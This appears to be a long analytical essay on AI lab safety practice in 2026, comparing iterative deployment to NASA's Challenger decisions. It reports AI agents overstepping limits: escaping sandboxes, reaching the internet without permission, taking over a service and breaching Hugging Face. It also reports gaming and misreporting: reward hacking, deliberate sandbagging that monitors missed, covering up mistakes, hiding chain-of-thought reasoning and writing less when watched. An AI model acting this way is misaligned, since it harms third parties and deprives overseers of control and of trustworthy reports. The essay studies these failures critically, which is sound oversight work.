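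Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release of GPT-2, objected to the company's account of its own history. He considered GPT-2's cautious release an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also argued that the account shifted the burden of proof onto people who wanted to delay a release, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop the company from going ahead.

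The policy makes such evidence hard to get. If developers can learn about a danger only by releasing a model, nobody can have it beforehand, and the case for waiting will always look speculative. The engineers at Thiokol were in much the same position when they had to prove that the motor would fail.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, the policy's most prominent critic from inside OpenAI, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework.

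Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's main charge, that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access.

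The first part of the charge is nearly true by definition, since a company that relies on deployment to reveal faults will deploy some models with faults. OpenAI could accept this and reply that small failures help prevent large ones. That reply works if the company notices each failure, can reverse it, and fixes the cause before releasing a more powerful model. The GPT-4o update largely met these conditions. An attack on another company's computers does not meet them, because restoring an earlier model won't undo the break-in.

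Robinson's stronger argument is about irreversible failures. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he cited a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, Robinson reasoned, a company can't count on correcting its mistakes afterwards. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a loss is, and a record of failures that OpenAI could correct provides little evidence about that.

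In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the policy had "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but he thinks it became inadequate with agents, which take actions in the world. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his colleagues smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices". Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where conscientious people followed a process that let the risk grow.

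Robinson wanted AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. He wanted redundancy like that of nuclear plants and busy airports, where one person's error does not lead to disaster. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

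Unlike most people who described OpenAI's shortened tests, Robinson gave his name and had direct knowledge of many launches. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the models to outsiders. He is therefore a better witness to how the company prepared its launches than to how likely a model is to escape human control. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which is a reason to read the essay as advocacy but not to doubt its facts.

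### Replies from OpenAI and its staff

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can "safely manage and secure". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* includes the rest of the sentence, in which the company says it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had done both in the preceding weeks. The reply shows that the company is willing to stop after it finds a danger, but Robinson had complained that it finds too many dangers by trial and error.

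Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training. If this works, the company will rely less on failures in use to discover problems.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, largely agreed with Robinson. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, he called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate for the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz disputes that the need for better practices is new. He argues that developers should have prepared for the newer models before they existed, and that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for systems more intelligent than people.

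Brundage went further than he had in 2025 and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but not after people had linked many deaths to AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it and called the policy "a massive success". The employee argued that if AI now proved too dangerous to scale much further, the world would have learned this thanks to iterative deployment.

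This defence is partly right. Had developers kept their models secret until they were very powerful, outsiders would have had far less experience of how AI fails and less reason to demand safeguards. But by this reasoning, every failure counts as a success because it reveals a danger. The Challenger launch would also count as a success, because it ended the argument about the O-rings. A policy of learning from releases has to be judged by whether people could have learned the same thing with less harm.

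The defence also wrongly credits public releases with revealing the problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release had exposed the problem to ordinary users. The attack revealed a danger in how the company tested its models.

### Releasing to learn and releasing with known faults

In his exchange with roon, Brundage drew a distinction that is more useful than either man's verdict on the policy. He said that companies should "obviously" learn from experience what they can't learn without it. He objected to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up the release but not the learning. He thought the term "iterative deployment" had come to excuse sloppiness because people used it for both practices.

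In describing what it learned from the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Learning this probably required real users, because professional testers can't easily discover how hundreds of millions of people will use a product, or how a habit develops over months.

OpenAI didn't need a full release to discover the sycophancy. It knew of the risk, had a written rule against sycophancy, and could have tested for it in advance, as it later did. It released the model without checking for a fault it had reason to expect, though it didn't know the model was sycophantic. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Nobody has published a figure for how many were harmed, but if one in 100,000 of them had used the updated model and acted on seriously bad advice from it, that would have been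 5,000 people.

Developers can also start learning from use on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work independently for long periods. Staff encountered failures that the pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

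OpenAI presented the episode as confirmation of iterative deployment, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. The episode supports that claim, but it also shows that a company can learn from using a model internally, without exposing the public to it. Internal use is still risky if the model can attack other people's computers, so such a model needs containment even then.

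A ban on releasing models with known faults would be unworkable, since every language model sometimes states falsehoods and a determined attacker can usually get around some of its safeguards. The decision to release should depend on how much harm the fault could do, whether the company could fix or study it first, and what the company expects to learn from the release. The company could write down its assessment of each before launch, along with the results that would make it withdraw the model. Outsiders could then tell whether it had released the model to learn something or had found a lesson in the failure afterwards.

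OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reported that the model had become better at hiding its intentions, would have been a good place to do this. By publishing the finding, OpenAI gave outsiders a chance to object, which NASA did not do with the O-ring damage. But OpenAI also released the model despite the finding, and the next model's testers could treat that level of concealment as the baseline.

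## Risk thresholds and ratings from one model to the next

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating in its safety framework, and began releasing the model two days later. In 2023 the company had said it would release only models that scored "medium" or below. The release conflicts with that commitment less than it appears to, because the old score described a model with its safeguards in place, while the new rating describes what the model could do without them. Whether OpenAI now tolerates more risk therefore depends on how both the rules and the ratings changed from one release to the next.

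### OpenAI's rule for release

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of danger, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought it set the critical thresholds too high.

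OpenAI (2025) restated the rule in a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit and replaced it 67 days later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the low and medium levels and the score after safeguards, so it rates only what a model can do. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

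OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revised framework as a move to stronger requirements. The new version does require a written report on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains, but its final test is less definite. Reviewers used to rate the model with safeguards on the same four-level scale as the model without them. Now they decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, without a set figure, and they also consider how much risk other companies' models already pose.

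OpenAI gave a good reason for rewriting the rule. Until then, it had considered its models safe in these areas mainly because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm, and it expected that to change soon. A model that can do severe harm is safe to release only if its safeguards work, so a framework for such models has to cover safeguards in more detail.

### Three ratings in fourteen months

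OpenAI released its first High model three months after changing the rule.

| Date | Model | New rating | Condition of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards and restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |

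The 2023 rule would have allowed these releases if safeguards brought their risk scores down to medium. OpenAI no longer publishes the score with safeguards in place, so nobody outside the company can say whether the rule would have stopped any of them.

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't know about) and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

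OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a web browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, the outside testing firm, saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to keep the model at High, but it chose the higher-risk rating.

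OpenAI also changed its biology tests for this release, retiring two of the three it had used to look for Critical ability and adding three new ones. The change did not help Astra avoid a worse rating. The model scored below the threshold on all four tests in the new set, and far below the old thresholds on the two retired tests. OpenAI set the new thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary and expects to revise them.

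### The missing Critical standard

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when Astra reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

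OpenAI therefore had no published Critical standard that anyone could use to check Astra's safeguards. On 7 August it listed new security controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. This complies with the framework if listing the controls counts as specifying a Critical standard, but not if the framework required a finished standard first.

The company did slow down. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, both in training and in use, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed for that work.

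OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that these safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with attacks, and the company added defences against them.

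OpenAI delayed the release and added protections, a much stronger response than NASA's waiver for the O-ring joint. But it set the Critical standard while deciding whether Astra met it, with a finished product waiting to be released. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, made a recommendation, and more senior leaders approved the release.

### When a model's reasoning is harder to monitor

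Astra's card also reports a bad result for which OpenAI had set no threshold. Models such as Astra reason in writing before they answer, and this "chain of thought" often shows what they are trying to do. OpenAI uses other AI models, called monitors, to check this reasoning for signs of misconduct, but this works only if the reasoning reveals it.

One group of tests measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The tester might tell it to alternate capital and lowercase letters, or to think about something unrelated to the question. Given the second instruction, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI released all three models within five months.

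Astra can also solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI gave models math problems and required immediate answers. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while Astra did so on problems that take people 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

These abilities could undermine the tests behind the ratings. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which covered actions as well as reasoning, flagged almost none of either model's mistakes. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to hide its abilities this way, "we would likely be unable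 to catch it reliably".

OpenAI had instructed Astra to cheat in these tests, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. Monitors that could see its actions were much better at catching sabotage. In several tests they caught it every time or almost every time, though OpenAI's regular system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. Astra also failed to conceal long calculations that it needed to write out. A more troubling result came from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target. When the instructions also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, though nobody had asked it to evade the monitor.

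OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved. The card gives no figure for the limit, so OpenAI could still set it to fit the next model's results.

### Safer than the last model, or safe enough

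An absolute standard sets a fixed level that every model must meet, while a relative standard compares each model with the one before. Astra's card includes absolute standards for capabilities, such as the Critical threshold, but for behavior it mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

One test placed the models in simulated office work and blocked something they needed, for example with an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training ended, so the improvement is unlikely to come from practice on the same task. Astra's result is a large success relative to Sol's, but it would fall far short of an absolute standard that required a model to respect such restrictions in, for example, 99% of runs.

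The choice of test can also determine which model looks safer. In one difficult hacking exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI later reported that in simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it was more skilled. It may also have recognized that nothing in the exercise was real.

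In an earlier version of AISI's test, reported in the card, the rate was about 12%. It fell to 0.4% when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, so the behavior depends heavily on the task's wording. None of these comparisons shows how often an attack would happen in real use, or what rate would be too high.

A purely relative standard can permit a large increase in risk without anyone approving one. Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a company will release a model if it carries no more than 20% more risk than the last. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is:

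risk = starting risk × 1.2^*n*

After ten releases the risk is 6.2 times the starting level. If the first model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the tenth successor would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance. Each set of reviewers would have approved only a modest increase. An absolute ceiling of 2 in 10,000 would have stopped the fourth successor.

A company could forbid any increase in risk from one model to the next, but its tests might not detect one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and its successor in 12%, a relative rise of 20%. Testers would need about 3,800 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting the same relative rise in rarer misbehavior takes many more runs, and the most serious kinds are usually the rarest.

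OpenAI's framework partly guards against this problem by tying some comparisons to a fixed date. Its biology threshold is based on how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for speeding up AI research uses 2024 as the baseline. A company can't raise those baselines by releasing another model.

Comparisons with the previous model are still useful because they reveal sudden changes, such as the drop in refusals that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety results also sometimes improve between releases. When OpenAI tested models alone on requests for severely dangerous biological help, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers 4.2% of the time. OpenAI accepted a slightly higher rate of 5.7% in GPT-5.6 Sol, then reduced it to 0.2% in Astra.

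Such series are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly recognize tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 2.8% of cases, and Astra's did in 9.6%. Apollo Research, an outside group that had three days with Astra, found such signs in 41.1% of its own runs, up from 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore considered Astra's low rates of misbehavior weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported even more test awareness.

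### Anthropic's thresholds and its change to "low"

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so the burden of proof was on those who thought the model was safe enough without them.

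Later models did so well on many of Anthropic's tests that the tests no longer helped to rule out a danger. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged this for most of the automated tests of whether a model could take over AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

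Employees who use a model every day know things about it that a test can miss. OpenAI would have done better to listen to its testers before its GPT-4o update. But those testers warned against a release, while Anthropic's employees provided the main evidence that a threshold had not been crossed. Employees of the company selling the model are not independent judges, and they may share blind spots.

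When Anthropic could not rule out a danger in 2025, it strengthened its safeguards, but in the same position in 2026 it looked for another kind of evidence. This change may be a sign of drift, but it has a reasonable defence. A test that a model passes too easily may just be a bad test, and treating every such pass as proof of danger would make the rating meaningless. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, which was one of the things the next threshold would have required.

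Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. The company deserves credit for publishing the change, but readers can't tell from these labels whether the risk grew slightly or became ten times as large.

The new word, "low", could also hide later increases in risk. Anthropic recently described the risk as "very low", but if it rates several successive models "low", each will seem no worse than the last, even if the risk rises within that category. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic released its next flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. The card for any model after Opus 5.5 should compare it with Opus 5 as well as with its immediate predecessor.

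### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Both companies can reply that their thresholds never forbade release. They designed most of the thresholds to identify when a model needs stronger protections, much as a building code requires sprinklers above a certain height without banning tall buildings. By this account, rising ratings show that the system works, because the companies detected each increase in capability and added safeguards.

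The reply is persuasive for OpenAI's ratings in biology and cybersecurity. Each new rating came with new safeguards, and the Critical rating delayed a flagship product. OpenAI also published the rating and many unflattering results, whereas the launch constraint on the O-rings never reached the top two levels of NASA's reviews. Mowshowitz, who notes that David Robinson was the lead writer of Astra's card, thinks the card "is screaming that things are horribly wrong", and a company trying to hide the problem would not have published it.

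The reply does not cover the decline in monitoring or Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low". Neither company had said in advance what it would do if those measures got worse, so the results did not automatically trigger any action. OpenAI reported the decline, promised to investigate and released the model. A worse result can most easily become normal in these two cases, because the next model only has to avoid being much worse again.

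### Evidence that would separate the two readings

OpenAI could publish its limit on declining monitorability as a number, along with the test for it, before it tests the next model. Outsiders would then see whether the company held back a model that crossed the limit or changed the limit so the model could pass. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes act on poor alignment results, but it had not published a figure that would bind it next time.

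Developers could also keep one old model as a permanent comparison. If every system card included GPT-5.5 as well as the latest predecessor, and testers ran both on the same version of each test as the new model, a slow decline would be visible. Readers can't reliably make this comparison themselves, because OpenAI warns that changes to its tests and graders make scores from different cards generally not comparable.

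The rewritten framework will also provide evidence. OpenAI may derive its Critical standard from the harm it wants to prevent, in which case Astra's safeguards may fall short. If OpenAI instead adopts Astra's safeguards as the standard, it will have turned one release decision into the rule for later ones, much as NASA did with the cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's engines.

The most direct evidence may come from how OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards. At launch, OpenAI said the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access. If it relaxed them after measuring how often they blocked harmless work and confirming that they still stopped attacks, it would be learning. If it relaxed them mainly because several months had passed without a disaster, it would be relying on the same kind of evidence that reassured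 NASA after 24 flights.

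## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond the limits of their tests, and in a few cases they broke into other organizations' computers. The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Smaller anomalies preceded the attack, as they had the Challenger launch. Vaughan looked for the point at which people at NASA had recorded O-ring damage as acceptable, and OpenAI has published enough dates to partly search for the same point in its own case.

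### The model that posted in public

One of the failures that led OpenAI to suspend internal use of its long-running model occurred in a test in the spring. The model's task was to improve the training of a small language model, the goal of a public contest, and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. Under the contest's instructions, entrants were supposed to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, got past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites, and posted its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method in record-setting entries.

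OpenAI said earlier models had stopped when they met such a restriction. Before restoring limited access to this model, the company replayed sessions in which the model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed "low-severity". In one of these, the model issued a command to shut down every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The damage would have been confined to that machine, so the rating may be fair, but OpenAI did not explain whether it was based on actual or potential damage.

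The pause and the new tests were a sound response, but disclosure was slow. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed the event at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicly celebrating the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehavior. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

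### Ten weeks of smaller incidents

That attack followed weeks of related activity, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists by date. On 20 April an agent wrote a file to an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began using the service to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed internet access.

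An internal team observed some of this in late May. OpenAI has not published how the team rated it, whom they told, or whether anyone changed anything. Training continued, and the model that later led the attack was partly trained while the message board and internet access were available. An anomaly that nobody stopped could therefore shape the next model. This made it more dangerous than a scorched O-ring, which engineers replaced before the next flight.

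On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the service during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents kept control of the service for another week.

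The service failed under the load on 4 July. This time responders found the takeover, opened a security incident, and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response, although responders had identified the board eight days before.

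Agents got around the repair less than a day after testing resumed. They reached the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, four days after discovering the takeover. A version of that model without its usual safeguards took part in the attack that began two days later. OpenAI has not said in either of its August accounts whether the people who approved the release knew about the takeover. If they did know, they might reasonably have considered it a fault in the test environment, since the public version had protections that the tested version lacked.

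### How OpenAI learned of the breach

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

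The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 19 July another alert flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected the two cases on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement a day later. OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly once it knew, but it found out through the second break-in and with help from Hugging Face.

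OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model that had led the attack and paused some of its other training. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. The company now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that gives them access to tools.

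It also now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, a run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule still depends on monitors rating the alert as severe enough.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

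Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early press accounts instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

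Much of the activity came from tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, one on the grounds that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical".

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

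The narrow scope is the more serious limit for the question of normalization. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript dates from after tests resumed on 7 July. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked, but not why staff let the run continue on 27 June. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, could ask Mulloy, Lund and Boisjoly that kind of question directly.

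According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. That may mean many people knew about this behavior before the attack, or that they learned of it while investigating afterwards.

### Other companies and the September disclosures

Other developers had incidents too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of its incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back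 to April. Describing the tests as misconfigured places the fault in how people set them up.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" and said it would now investigate and report such cases. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's models had covered up mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. Later that month OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it did not consider any of these interactions a breach.

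Outsiders used stronger language. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) credits Transluce, an independent testing laboratory, with revealing that OpenAI's agents had "hacked U.S. and Australian government websites". The choice of word affects what a company counts as an anomaly, as it did when NASA's booster project stopped treating O-ring erosion as one.

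| Incident | How the developer classed it | Change before the next test or use | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model posts publicly, spring | Unwanted behavior | Use paused, tests and monitoring added | At least 10 weeks |
| Message board and internet access, late May | Not published | None published | About 10 weeks |
| Alert about ExploitGym, 27 June | No need to stop | None, the run continued | Up to 60 days |
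| Takeover of the software service, found 5 July | Security incident | Service rebuilt, known route blocked | About a month |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July | Security incident, later a "warning shot" | Test disabled, model shut down | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three organizations, from April | Misconfigured tests | — | About 3 months or more for the earliest |
| US government websites, disclosed September | Not breaches | Some training paused | — |

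In late September, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and Axios's unnamed sources knew of no tangible harm.

That total means little unless we know how many runs the companies examined. OpenAI says it has reviewed millions of past runs, and one set of ExploitGym experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 incidents were found in 3 million runs, the rate would be 1%, and many of the incidents could be trivial. The reassurance about harm also deserves caution, because the May incidents had caused no known harm either, yet they were the ones that mattered most in July.

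### Whether anyone accepted the smaller incidents

The advice of 27 June is the closest thing to a recorded acceptance. Responders had seen the message board and the movement through the network, and someone decided the test could continue. OpenAI has not published the reasons. The staff may have known of similar activity in May and considered it routine. They may also have thought the activity was part of the test, since a test of hacking ability is bound to set off alarms meant to detect hackers.

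NASA's engineers set a tolerable level of O-ring erosion, but no published document sets one for such behavior. There is also no sign that a later decision cited the one on 27 June. On 5 July, responders treated the takeover as a serious incident and fixed its immediate cause. The fix closed one route, but the larger problem was that agents kept looking for routes. Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring launch constraint had the same weakness.

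Structural secrecy explains more of the record than acceptance of deviance does. The team that saw the message board in May, the responders who saw it in June and the leaders who approved the July repair each knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the attack. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could".

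There is better evidence that people had come to accept the general kind of behavior. Developers use the term "reward hacking" for a model earning a high score in a way they did not intend, and OpenAI's technical report describes this as a common, long-standing problem found in every current frontier model. The Decoder notes that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. When every model cheats sometimes, one more case doesn't stand out, as Vaughan found with O-ring erosion. OpenAI says it had nonetheless patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed.

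### Drift, poor security or unsolved alignment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, report that security practitioners mostly blame the incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions. This is a simpler explanation than drift, and OpenAI's findings support it. Many jobs shared credentials, and a service the agents could reach had internet access. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

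Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. The practitioners' view also understates how hard the breach was to prevent. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model's actions) that OpenAI had tested. A security engineer could answer that this is why a system should never rely on a single barrier, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

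Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, and argue that existing norms of organizational governance would have too. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect today's methods to fall behind unless companies invest in better ones. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

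Poor security and drift can occur together. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so the absence of escapes reflected how the models behaved and was little evidence that the sandboxes were secure. OpenAI's staff may have taken that absence as a sign that their barriers were strong, which would be false assurance from prior success, or they may never have thought much about the barriers, which would be neglect. The published record is consistent with either explanation.

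Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to access, and that the probing became more frequent during one training run. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then carried on. Changing the on-call procedure would not have removed that tendency.

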